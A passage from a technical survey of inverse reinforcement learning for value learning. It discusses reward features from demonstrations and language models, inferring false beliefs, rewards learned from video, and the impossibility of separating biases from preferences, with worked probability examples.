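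They instead teach the robot one feature at a time. To teach "close to the laptop", a person places the arm above the laptop and moves it steadily away. The person doesn't have to score any position, because the robot uses only the order, in which each position has at least as much of the feature as every later one. A typical recording of 31 positions gives 465 such comparisons. Once the robot has learned the features, it needs only a few corrections or demonstrations to learn how to weigh them.

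In experiments where the robot lacked one relevant feature, this method came closer to the true reward than a neural network at every amount of data tested, even though the network received more data points. The network's error did not fall steadily with up to ten demonstrations, although the network eventually learned a good reward that depended on a single simple feature. Beginners who taught the missing feature with a mouse in a simulator did worse than experts, but their features still led to better rewards than those the network learned. When the robot had to learn every feature from scratch, the results with beginners were less clear.

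The method brings back some of the advantages of a short list, but the person has to know which feature is missing and be able to demonstrate more and less of it. Distance from a laptop is easy to demonstrate. Bobu and colleagues expect slowing down near objects to be harder, and it is hard to imagine a movement that would demonstrate privacy or fairness.

### Features from language models

In the past few years, researchers have used large language models to supply some of what demonstrations leave out. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, taught a robot arm to hand over a coffee mug from demonstrations paired with short instructions, such as "Stay away from the laptop". In simulation, a program generated both the demonstrations and the instructions. For the tests on a real arm, two experts guided the robot by hand according to preferences they had been given. The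 robot's state consisted of 19 numbers for the positions and rotations of the arm and the things around it. The language model GPT-4o read the instruction and marked each number as relevant (mⱼ = 1) or irrelevant (mⱼ = 0). During training, the program added random noise to one number at a time and applied the penalty

Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) · |R(s⁽ʲ⁾) − R(s)|

where s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with noise in its j-th number. The penalty pushes the reward function to ignore whatever the language model marked as irrelevant.

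In simulation, a comparison method that received the same instructions but no marks needed an average of 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do equally well. On a real arm, the new method's paths fell short of the best available by 45 per cent less than the comparison method's. When the researchers deleted the numbers marked irrelevant instead of using the penalty, the language model's errors made the results worse. With the penalty, the program could sometimes overrule a wrong mark.

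When the instruction was clear, GPT-4o marked every relevant number, but about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. Given a vague instruction such as "Stay away", it missed 9 per cent of the relevant numbers, and almost half of the numbers it marked were irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues then had a second model, GPT-5, compare the demonstration with the shortest path and guess the full instruction. This reduced the share of marked numbers that were irrelevant to about 30 per cent but did not reduce omissions, which were 12 per cent. Newer models would probably do better. Omissions are the more worrying error, because the penalty then trains the reward function to ignore something the person cares about.

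*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having a language model write the whole reward function as a Python program. The model receives demonstrations and examples of random behaviour, but no description of the task. It writes several candidate programs and revises them based on which states they score wrongly, while a search procedure keeps the best. In simulated maze tasks, GRACE used eight demonstrations per task, while GAIL, an established neural-network method, used 2,000. On a task that required opening two doors, agents trained with GRACE's reward always succeeded, and those trained with GAIL succeeded 37 per cent of the time.

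An engineer can also read the program and may notice what it leaves out, which is hardly possible with a neural network. But GRACE did worse than GAIL with 200 demonstrations on a simulated humanoid body, whose state is a long array of numbers. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model struggled to reason about so many numbers, and they consider neural networks better suited to images.

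Both methods need less data because the language model already encodes much of what matters in such tasks. This makes them the most promising replacements for a hand-written list when the target is human values, since people have written far more about what they care about than any engineer could list. The evidence so far comes from tasks involving mugs, mazes, simulated bodies and a phone's clock app, where researchers can compare the result with a known goal. Hwang and colleagues also chose the 19 numbers themselves, so their language model could only select from those.

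### Whether one number is enough

All these methods still produce a single number for each state. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) objects that such a number can rank outcomes but cannot record why someone values them. In the paper's example, Miriam gets a flu vaccination because she doesn't want the flu. An IRL program may infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, which gives it no basis for predicting that she would also welcome other ways of avoiding the flu.

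He proposes to compute the value of an outcome as its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other things the person values. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and staying well is worth 0, and that she believes vaccination cuts her risk from 15 to 5 per cent. Being vaccinated is then worth −5 − (−15) = 10 to her, entirely because it makes flu less likely. If she learns that this year's vaccine doesn't work, that value drops to zero, but a program that had stored 10 as the reward for being vaccinated would still try to get her vaccinated.

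This objection applies more to utility functions in general than to IRL. A Markov decision process already separates a state's reward from its value, which includes the rewards expected to follow. If the reward depends only on having the flu and the transition probabilities include the effect of the vaccine, a program can work out that vaccination is worthwhile, and when it stops being so. De Font-Reaulx himself notes that reinforcement learning has the tools to represent such relations. But Miriam's visit to the clinic fits a reward for being vaccinated just as well as a reward for avoiding the flu.

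The choice between the two can matter a great deal once a system optimises the learned reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either stay at an intermediate goal or move on to a final goal, which gives a large reward M but is followed by a very long time in an ordinary state. If the learned reward wrongly gives the intermediate goal even M/20 per step, the agent gets more reward on average by staying there forever, so it never reaches the final goal the person wanted.

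Other critics doubt that a single scale exists. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, there are no correct weights for a learner to find. Some engineers keep several objectives separate and discard an option only when another is better on one objective and at least as good on the others. Spizzirri replies that this postpones the problem, because the system must eventually pick one of the remaining options, using weights, an arbitrary rule or a human decision each time.

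Defenders of reward functions can answer that a rich enough reward encodes any choice behaviour. A reward of 1 for whatever action a person takes in each state, and 0 for every other action, makes that person's behaviour optimal, however complicated the reasons for it. If the choice depends on what happened yesterday, the state can include yesterday's events. Abbeel and Ng's extreme case, with one feature for each state-action pair, allows this reward.

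The answer is correct, but such a reward only restates the behaviour. It offers no guidance for situations the person has never faced, and it counts every mistake as the right choice. It also doesn't distinguish a hard choice from indifference. Suppose someone cannot decide between keeping a good job and moving to be near an ailing parent. If the two options had exactly the same value, a slightly higher salary would settle the matter, but for many people it would not. A reward function combined with Boltzmann rationality can reproduce the hesitation by giving the options nearly equal rewards, just as it would for two brands of soap. A machine can safely pick the soap for someone with no preference, but the same near-tie would also allow it to decide whether the person should move, without asking them.

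## A known environment with recorded states and actions

In the standard IRL problem, as in the driving study, the learner starts with the states, the actions and the transition probabilities. It also receives a record of state-action pairs (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on. The problem assumes that the demonstrator knows the current state as well as the learner does.

In Bayesian IRL, all of this enters one formula:

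P(R | record) ∝ P(R) · P(a₀|s₀,R) · P(a₁|s₁,R) · …

P(R) is the probability the learner gives to the reward function R before seeing the recorded behavior. Each later factor is the probability that someone with that reward would take the recorded action in the recorded state. Computing these factors requires the full list of actions, because a choice is evidence of what someone wants only when compared with the options they passed up. It also requires the transition probabilities, to work out where the other actions would have led.

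Steinhardt and Evans find the assumptions reasonable for an expert parking a car, since instruments can log the steering and braking and a car simulator can supply the transitions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications* relaxes them a little by extending a well-known algorithm to robots that lose sight of the agent they are observing, or know only part of how it moves. Its experiments include slipping past a patrol and learning from human demonstrations how to sort fruit. In these experiments the robot misses some of the states, but engineers have already defined them. For human values, the data would be videos, books and web logs, and nobody has defined the states.

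### Recognising an action

Any record of human behaviour is potential data for IRL, which is part of its appeal, but a video doesn't come divided into states and actions or include transition probabilities. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a film of two pilots flying a plane. Each frame shows only part of the situation, and the film may jump forward in time. Some actions are as slight as a nudge of the controls or a nod to the other pilot.

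Better computer vision can help with all of that, but Steinhardt and Evans's next example is harder. Someone attacks one of the pilots, who hits back by reflex. If the pilot's blow counts as an action, it adds a factor to the product above, and reward functions that favour hitting the attacker become more probable. If it counts as something that happened to the pilot, like a sneeze, it adds no factor. The formula doesn't specify which events count as actions. An engineer who uses a ready-made action classifier adopts its definition of an action, probably without noticing. Steinhardt and Evans argue that the learner can't work out which events are actions either, because it never observes the mental processes that connect a person's rewards to their movements.

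A behavioural test could check whether a movement changes when its consequences change, as a chosen action should and a pure reflex should not. This would probably classify sneezes correctly, but many movements fall in between. People who bite their nails can stop for an hour if someone pays them, and then start again without noticing. The engineer would have to decide how sensitive to consequences a movement must be to count as an action.

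A program that copies a person's policy instead of inferring a reward must still recognise the person's actions before it can copy them. Copying also adds a new problem, because a software agent would never do most of what people do in films and books.

Web logs look more promising. A social network can store what was on the screen along with every click and scroll, which gives something close to state-action pairs. Steinhardt and Evans point out that many people have limited ability to use a computer, and that preferences about physical activities are hard to learn from behaviour on one. The log also omits what happens away from the screen, so it may not show whether someone closed a message unread because they dislike the sender or because the doorbell rang.

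The list of available actions can also be wrong. Suppose someone takes the stairs every day because the lift needs a key they don't have. If the learner's list includes taking the lift, it will infer that the person strongly dislikes lifts, and each further climb will strengthen that inference.

### The closed café

Even a perfect record of states and actions leaves out what the person believed. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who goes to a café without knowing that it has closed. A learner that assumes the person had full knowledge of the environment will infer that they wanted something else, such as a walk.

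An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. Suppose the learner considers two reward functions. In one, the person wants a drink (prior probability 0.8), and in the other, the person likes walking (0.2). Staying at home is worth 0. For someone who wants a drink, going to the café is worth 2 if it is open and −1 if it is closed, because the walk is an effort. For someone who likes walking, going is worth 1 either way. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 2, the person sets out with the following probabilities:

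| | Knows the café is closed | Believes the café is open |
|---|---|---|
| Wants a drink | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| Likes walking | 0.88 | 0.88 |

A learner without a belief variable uses only the first column, since the café is in fact closed. After observing the trip, it computes

P(drink | went) = (0.8 × 0.12) / (0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.35

so it now thinks a liking for walks more likely. Now add a variable for what the person believed, and suppose there is a 0.7 chance that they thought the café was open. Someone who wants a drink then sets out with probability 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.12 ≈ 0.72, and

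P(drink | went) = (0.8 × 0.72) / (0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.88) ≈ 0.77

The trip has barely changed what the learner infers about the drink, but it has raised from 0.7 to 0.89 the probability that the person thought the café was open, because that belief helps explain the trip.

More data makes the first learner worse. If the café keeps irregular hours and the person makes three such trips, its probability that the person wanted a drink falls to about 1 per cent. The second learner, which allows for a new mistake each evening, still puts it at 69 per cent. The 0.7 chance of a mistaken belief need not be accurate, since after one trip the drink remains the better explanation as long as that chance is above about 12 per cent. But the chance has to be estimated from something other than the trip. The person's behaviour at the door would be useful evidence, because someone who likes walking has no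 reason to stop there, while someone who wanted a drink will probably read the sign and go home.

Other cases are harder to fix. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. The person may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or want its side effects, and each explanation implies different preferences. They also describe someone who keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them. A learner that observes only the key presses might infer that the person likes resetting passwords. Errors can also arise when the person has information the learner lacks. If a driver has heard on the radio that a road is blocked, a sensible detour looks to the learner like a mistake or a taste for side streets.

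### Inferring beliefs along with rewards

The usual way to represent limited knowledge is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent sees only observations that depend on the state. It keeps a belief b, which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it as observations arrive. The agent's choice depends on this belief, so P(a|s,R) becomes P(a|b,R), and the learner must infer b as well as R.

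Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for an agent that walks around a small grid of streets with several places to eat. In one example, the agent takes a long way round to a vegetarian café, past a noodle shop that is closed. Their program finds that the agent may have chosen the route at random, to avoid the temptation of a doughnut shop, or because it wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. An agent that firmly believed the shop was open would be most likely to take this route if it loved noodles, but if it knew the shop was closed, the route gives no evidence about whether it likes them. People who judged the same kind of behaviour also offered a range of explanations, and the program's probabilities could predict how plausible they found each one.

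Other programs have inferred false beliefs in richer settings. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020) uses video of the Sally–Anne test, in which someone moves an object while its owner isn't looking. The program has to tell whether the owner still knows where the object is. Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2023), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, observed teams of three playing a rescue mission in the video game Minecraft. One player in each team had a different key explaining what the markers on the doors meant. Their model inferred the resulting false beliefs much better than chance and about as well as human observers.

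In all these studies, the researchers knew which belief might be false and built a variable for it. Without that restriction, joint inference becomes much harder, and some work avoids it. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives the general formula for inferring an agent's goal and its whole history of beliefs from its actions, but then assumes that the agent knows its environment perfectly.

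Inverse rational control handles the general case, in which an animal's rewards and its beliefs about the world are both unknown. Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow (2019), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, assume that the animal acts optimally for the world as it believes it to be, even if it performs badly in the real one. They describe its internal model with a few parameters θ, which cover its rewards, how it thinks actions change the world and how reliable it thinks its senses are. First, a neural network learns the best policy for every θ in a chosen range. Then the program searches for the θ whose policy makes the animal's actions most probable, working out at each step what an animal with that θ would have believed.

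Daptardar and colleagues tested their method on a neuroscience task in which an agent in a virtual world must reach a "firefly" that flashes briefly and then disappears. They used simulated agents, so they knew the right answers. In the simpler, one-dimensional version, the true parameters almost always fell within the estimate's 95 per cent error bars. In the two-dimensional version, the method also closely tracked where the agent thought the firefly was. But the parameters they list for these tests all concern movement, namely how strongly the agent expects its controls to act and how much random error it expects. This is good evidence that the method can recover beliefs when the agent's goal is roughly known. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that inferring both dynamics and rewards is in general an ill-posed problem, solvable only if the model is constrained enough. They add that a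 good fit to a real animal would not prove that the animal belongs to the family of models they chose.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, separate the two unknowns by giving people tasks with known rewards. In the Boltzmann model, the value of an action satisfies

Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the next state, drawn from the transition probabilities T, and V(s′) is the value of being there. Ordinary IRL takes the real T and looks for R. Reddy and colleagues fix R and look for the T that makes the person's actions most probable, which is the person's own idea of how the world works. One task is not enough, because any behaviour makes sense for someone who believes that every button leads straight to the target. With several targets, that explanation fails.

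In one experiment, an artificial user moved through a simulated 7 by 7 grid with scrambled beliefs about which way each direction button went. Standard IRL learned the wrong rewards from this user's attempts. The same IRL algorithm recovered accurate rewards once the program had learned those beliefs. A program that tried to learn the rewards and the beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method.

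Twelve people then played a game where they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. The program found that they steered as though the game ran more slowly than it did. The program used this to work out where each player was trying to go and adjusted the controls to take them there. Players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

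This is the most convincing result with real people, but it depends on tasks whose rewards the researchers know. Reddy and colleagues note that their method could in principle work without known rewards, but that learning the correct beliefs then usually becomes too difficult. In value learning, the rewards are unknown. Researchers could still set people small tasks with agreed goals, learn their beliefs from those tasks, and use the beliefs to interpret other behaviour. This might work for learning how someone thinks a wheelchair steers. It is much less clear which task would reveal what they believe about a medicine, though researchers could ask them.

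### Rewards from video

Roboticists now learn rewards from video without recorded actions. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, train a program to look at two frames of an expert's video and estimate how far apart they are:

d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

where u and v are the positions of the two frames and T here is the number of frames in the video. The distance is negative if the second frame comes earlier. When a robot practises the task, its reward at each step is the estimated distance between the last frame and the new one, so it gains by making the scene look more like a later part of the video. The robot also receives a signal when it completes the task.

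With 100 videos per task, robots reached almost perfect success on nine of ten simulated tasks within 200,000 steps of practice. They also did better on nine tasks than robots trained with the simulator's hand-written reward. For three tasks, Liu and colleagues combined 20 videos of people with one from the simulator. Neither source helped much alone, but together they raised success substantially.

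The method assumes that later frames in a video are closer to what the demonstrator wants. Liu and colleagues note that it struggles with back-and-forth movements, because a hand reaching for a drawer can look the same as a hand leaving it. A video of the café trip presents a different problem. It ends with the person at a locked door, so the learned reward would rise all the way to the door. *Yuheng* (2026) replaces elapsed time with labels for how much of the task is done, which would help here only if the labeller knew what the person had come for. According to *Dream2Reward* (2026), recent large reward models for robots mostly score progress, preference or success, but someone has to specify the task before a program can score progress on it. *A Survey* (2025), a review of simulators and world models, describes another approach, which trains a video model on expert videos and gives behaviour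 more reward the more probable the model predicts it to be. This favours whatever experts usually do, including their usual mistakes.

The transition probabilities no longer have to come from an engineer either. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026), real robot arms learned without being given a simulator, prior training, a reward or a record of the demonstrator's actions. As a robot practises, it builds a world model, a neural network that predicts what its cameras will show after each action. A second network learns a reward that is high for changes seen in the demonstrations and low for changes the robot has produced itself. The robot uses both networks to plan. The table gives average success rates over three training runs and compares the method with behaviour cloning, which copies recorded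 actions.

| Task | New method, best version | New method, final version | Behaviour cloning, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block | 100% | 62% | 94% |
| Pick up and place an object | 82% | 68% | 12% |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55% | 35% | 34% |

The robot learned to pick up and place the object in under 40 minutes. A standard reinforcement learning method that received rewards and recorded actions never succeeded with the same amount of practice. When the robot had only the view from a fixed camera, it still pushed the block correctly in 63 per cent of trials, compared with 26 per cent for behaviour cloning.

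Han and colleagues' results weaken the case for treating known dynamics as a requirement of IRL, at least for tabletop tasks. But a person chose the best version afterwards, and the final versions did clearly worse. People also operated the robot to make the demonstrations, and even the video-only recordings show the robot, so there was no need to match a human body to a robot's. The reward depends on changes in the picture, so nobody has to label actions, but a twitch that appears in every demonstration would also count as part of the task.

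Other researchers try to infer the actions from the frames. One network takes two successive frames and produces a short code for what changed, and another predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. The code has to be short because a long one could contain the whole second frame. In *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023), codes learned this way corresponded closely to an environment's true actions, although the networks were trained without them.

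Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, applied the idea to ordinary online videos, which have no record of true actions to compare the codes with. A code may represent a camera movement, a person walking into the room or a car entering the frame, and it can easily pick up leaves moving in the wind. With a small added network that translates robot commands into codes, the model could still plan robot tasks almost as well as models trained on labelled robot data. Garrido and colleagues observe that the meaning of "action" is less clear in such videos. This hardly matters for prediction, since a model that treats the wind as an actor can still forecast how the leaves move. But a program that infers a person's values from the codes would have to distinguish that person's actions from other movement.

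### What still needs a decision

Michael Cohen writes in *IRL in General Environments* that IRL, as people usually describe it, feels nearly complete, as if it lacked only a stronger learning algorithm and an add-on for recognising human actions in video. He doubts that these are details. Typical algorithms assume a finite list of states, and their designers often don't specify how raw observations become a record of actions, or which other actions were available. Cohen discusses what might go wrong with one of the simplest proposals for filling these gaps. He says he had not seen anyone who presented an IRL proposal warn that recognising actions might jeopardise the whole plan, though Steinhardt and Evans had called it a difficult problem in 2017.

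A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's group at Berkeley, replied that experienced people there did not think IRL was nearly complete. The researcher also disagreed with Cohen's method of analysing an ideal learner that considers every possible environment and updates its probabilities perfectly. Cohen argues that any competent system must end up with a fairly accurate model of the world, so a flaw that remains in the ideal learner will probably appear in real ones too. The researcher answered that real AI systems will look nothing like the ideal learner, and that dividing an agent into goals, a world model and planning is the wrong way to think about agents.

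IRL makes this division, so Cohen's approach is useful for it, though the critic may be right about AI systems in general. The approach separates the problems that better prediction would solve from those it would not. With an ideal predictor, we could find out how planes respond to their controls, what was outside the frame and whether the lift needed a key. But it would forecast the pilot's blow equally well whether or not we counted the blow as an action, so its accuracy could not settle whether we should.

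Good perception and prediction can identify some mistaken beliefs, but they cannot always distinguish a belief from a value. Perception can establish whether the walker could see the sign or had looked up the opening hours, and a good predictor would know that the walker would have stayed at home if told the café was closed. That is strong evidence of a mistaken belief, and most people would agree on what the walker wanted. They would find it harder to agree about a widow who visits her husband's grave each Sunday to tell him the news. She may believe that he hears her, or she may value the visits whether he does or not, and she may never have separated the two. If a learner attributes the visits to a false belief, it will infer that she wants a conversation she cannot have, and may look for a substitute. If it treats the visits as something she values, it will help her get to the cemetery.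 Both models can fit every visit she has made, so the designer's choice of what to count as a belief would decide what the system does for her.

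## A demonstrator who is good at the task

People who know all the relevant facts still make bad choices out of habit or temptation. Standard IRL avoids most of this difficulty by assuming that the demonstrator is good at the task, meaning that they choose the best action every time, or at least more often than any worse one.

The learner needs this assumption because behaviour depends both on what a person wants and on how they turn wants into actions. Researchers represent this process as a planner p, which takes a reward function R and produces a policy π, so that π = p(R). The learner observes π and must infer R. If it assumes that p picks good actions, it can work out the best behaviour for each candidate reward function and keep the candidates whose best behaviour matches π. Without any assumption about p, it has no predicted behaviour to compare with π.

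### Random and systematic mistakes

Random mistakes do little harm as long as the learner's model allows for them. Suppose a traveller gets one more unit of reward from leaving early for the airport than from leaving late. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the traveller leaves early on about 73 trips in 100. The learner can recover the difference in reward from the odds, since ln(73/27) ≈ 1, and more trips make the estimate more precise. A learner that wrongly assumes β = 2 estimates the difference as 0.5, which is too small but still favours leaving early.

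Another traveller has the same preferences but underestimates the traffic every time and leaves late on 90 trips in 100. The same calculation gives ln(10/90) ≈ −2.2, so the learner infers a strong preference for leaving late. Data from 900 more trips like these would only strengthen this inference.

### What a perfect model of a person leaves out

If a perfect model of people yields only mimicry, as Christiano argues, then doing better than people requires a model of their mistakes. This need is already practical, because AI systems match or surpass people in many fields, from chess and Go to predicting the structure of proteins (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, 2026).

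Christiano isolates the difficulty with what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considers this problem wide open, even for a person who makes fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

Ordinary machine learning doesn't help, because it optimises for accurate prediction. The table already predicts perfectly, but it doesn't show which entries are mistakes. Christiano doubts that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals would be easier than describing all of human behaviour. He adds that the most likely principled answer to what the human brain optimises is something like reproductive success, which is not what anyone hopes to learn. Cognitive science might one day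 supply a better answer, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question was badly defined.

### Opposite rewards, same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a proof. Like Christiano, they assume that the learner already knows the person's whole policy. They then ask which pairs of a planner and a reward function would produce it. The person who leaves letters from the hospital unopened gives an idea of the range:

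| Planner | Reward | What a system that optimises this reward might do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | The person prefers not to know | Stop the letters from arriving |
| Anti-rational: always picks the worst option | The person prefers to know | Read the letters aloud |
| Indifferent: leaves letters unopened whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Anything at all |
| Rational, except when afraid | The person prefers to know | Offer to go through the letters together |

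Most people would find the last row the most sensible, but all four fit every observation.

The general proof is short. For any policy π, define a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Every reward function then fits the behaviour. The opposite of a sensible explanation fits too. For any planner p, define an opposite planner −p, which treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

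(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

An anti-rational planner with reward −R therefore behaves exactly like a rational planner with reward R.

A system with this much uncertainty cannot rule out a large shortfall by choosing cautiously. Suppose its policy has value V under R, where the best policy has value V_max and the worst has V_min. The policy falls short of the best by V_max − V under R, and by V − V_min under −R. These shortfalls add up to V_max − V_min, so at least one of them is at least half that total. Armstrong and Mindermann use a more general theorem to show that, for any policy, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst case.

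Scientists usually respond to this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any program that outputs a fitting pair (p, R) can also output π, with one extra instruction to apply p to R. So K(π) is at most K(p, R) plus a small constant.
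2. Any program that outputs π can also output the indifferent planner for π together with a reward of zero, again with a short extra instruction. So the complexity of this pair is at most K(π) plus a small constant.
3. Together, these mean that the indifferent pair is at most slightly more complex than any other pair that fits, including the simplest.

The same argument applies to a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with the reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Turning a sensible explanation (p, R) into its opposite, (−p, −R), adds only two minus signs to a program, so the two are almost equally simple.

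The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right pair of planner and reward is a single character. The proof assumes a language in which operations such as negation are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible planner would have to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. In one experiment, people's bids for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

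The conjecture is plausible, but the main conclusion doesn't depend on it. If simplicity can't distinguish R from −R, the learner can't rely on it alone to infer the reward. Observing an optimal agent in enough different environments can resolve much of the ordinary ambiguity about rewards, but more observations won't help here because the learner already knows everything the person would do.

### Assumptions that people share

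People infer what others want all the time, and they often agree about who is behaving irrationally, even though the impossibility result applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that they did not derive these assumptions from observing behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that building a small set of them into a learner would let it infer the rest from data.

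The agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In experiments on the Allais paradox, a problem about choosing between gambles, participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah, who has studied how biases affect reward inference, suggested that a system watching someone eat cake should allow for a bias towards short-term pleasure. Filan objected that a person can care about living long and still eat some cake.

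Large language models offer another source for these assumptions, since their training text is full of people judging one another's choices. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalls worrying in the mid-2010s that a cleaning robot would sweep away a carefully built house of cards. She says a current model can tell that the owner probably wants to keep the house of cards. She is more concerned that engineers have no reliable way to turn this knowledge into the objective a system optimises. In her example, a model asked for "yes or no" and an explanation rejected a plan to make people merely think they were happy, but it approved the plan when asked only for "yes or no". Newer models may be more consistent, but a learner that relied on their answers would still inherit any mistakes they make about people.

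Another reply is to learn how a person plans from tasks with known rewards, as Reddy and colleagues did for beliefs. Filan mentions a method from economics experiments, which is to pay people in lottery tickets. Someone who maximises expected utility values two tickets exactly twice as much as one, though twice the money may not be twice as good, so an experimenter can set rewards fairly precisely. The learner must then assume that the person plans the same way when deciding whether to marry or have an operation.

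### Learning the mistakes from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a neural network could learn a person's planner along with the rewards. They simulated demonstrators moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried positive or negative rewards. One demonstrator was optimal. The others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or inclined to overvalue immediate rewards in one of two ways. Each of the six also had a version that made random errors, making twelve in total.

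All the learning methods assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way on every grid. One method received the rewards for 7,000 grids, learned the planner from those, and inferred the rewards for another 1,000. A second method received no rewards. The researchers first trained its network to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator. Because the network started close to a rational planner, it was unlikely to end up at the anti-rational one.

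Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally with the rewards it inferred. The table shows the true reward this earned as a percentage of the highest possible.

| Method | Average over 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Demonstrator with random errors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect choices | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
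| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Learned planner, no special starting point | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planning algorithm that assumes near-perfect choices | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

The third column shows why the learner's model has to allow for noise. Random errors are easy to handle if the model allows for them, but they make the learner fail badly if the model assumes a perfect demonstrator.

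The version with neither known rewards nor a near-optimal start inferred almost worthless rewards, as the impossibility result would suggest, yet it predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards the same, it predicted 72 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's moves, compared with 64 per cent for the version that started near optimal. This supports Christiano's point that a more accurate model of behaviour need not describe what the person wants any better.

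When all the methods relied on the same kind of network, the two that used extra information did better on average than those with either fixed assumption. But the network was an imperfect planner, and this hurt performance more than learning the biases helped. The exact algorithm, which assumed near-perfect choices, beat both learned planners on all six demonstrators that made no random errors, even though five of them had systematic biases. Shah and colleagues suggest that this crude assumption succeeded because a biased demonstrator often still reaches the best square, and a learner that identifies this square can score well even if it misjudges the others.

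So the experiment was a fairly forgiving test of reward inference, and the benefits of the learned planners still hardly outweighed their drawbacks. Shah later told Filan that he was "not at all convinced" this line of work would matter for aligning very capable AI. He still expects such systems to infer what people want, but mostly by asking them, reading, and checking plans with them. He expects demonstrations to provide only a small part of the evidence.

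### When mistakes help

A learner with the right model of someone's mistakes can learn more from behaviour that includes mistakes than from flawless behaviour. Suppose a person values tea one, two or three units more than coffee. A perfect chooser takes tea every time, whichever the value, so the learner can't tell how strong the preference is. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the person takes tea 73, 88 or 95 per cent of the time respectively, so the learner can infer the strength of the preference from the rate.

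Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove that this advantage can be as large as one likes, and looked for it in other kinds of error. They started from the Bellman update, the calculation a rational planner repeats until it has the value V of every state:

V(s) ← maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · (R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′))

Each change to the Bellman update models a different kind of irrational person. Replacing the maximum over actions with a weighted average gives Boltzmann rationality. Inflating the probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching a good state s′ after action a gives an optimist. Repeating the update only a few times gives someone who doesn't look far ahead.

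Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments, with 64 candidate reward functions. They gave the learner the kind and strength of the irrationality. After 30 recorded steps, seven of the eight kinds allowed better inference of the reward than perfect rationality did, at least at some strength. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses.

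A similar effect appeared in a driving simulator, where a car had to merge into traffic and there were four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead made much the same manoeuvre under all four, so the learner did barely better than guessing. A driver who planned three steps ahead left the road to overtake if the reward function gave speed enough weight, and merged otherwise. With this driver, the learner's score corresponded to assigning a probability of about 50 per cent to the right reward function, compared with 25 per cent for a guess.

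The learner did much worse when it assumed Boltzmann rationality and the simulated person had some other bias. It could give the true reward a lower probability than it had before observing anything. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby without considering a larger one further away. The Boltzmann learner infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

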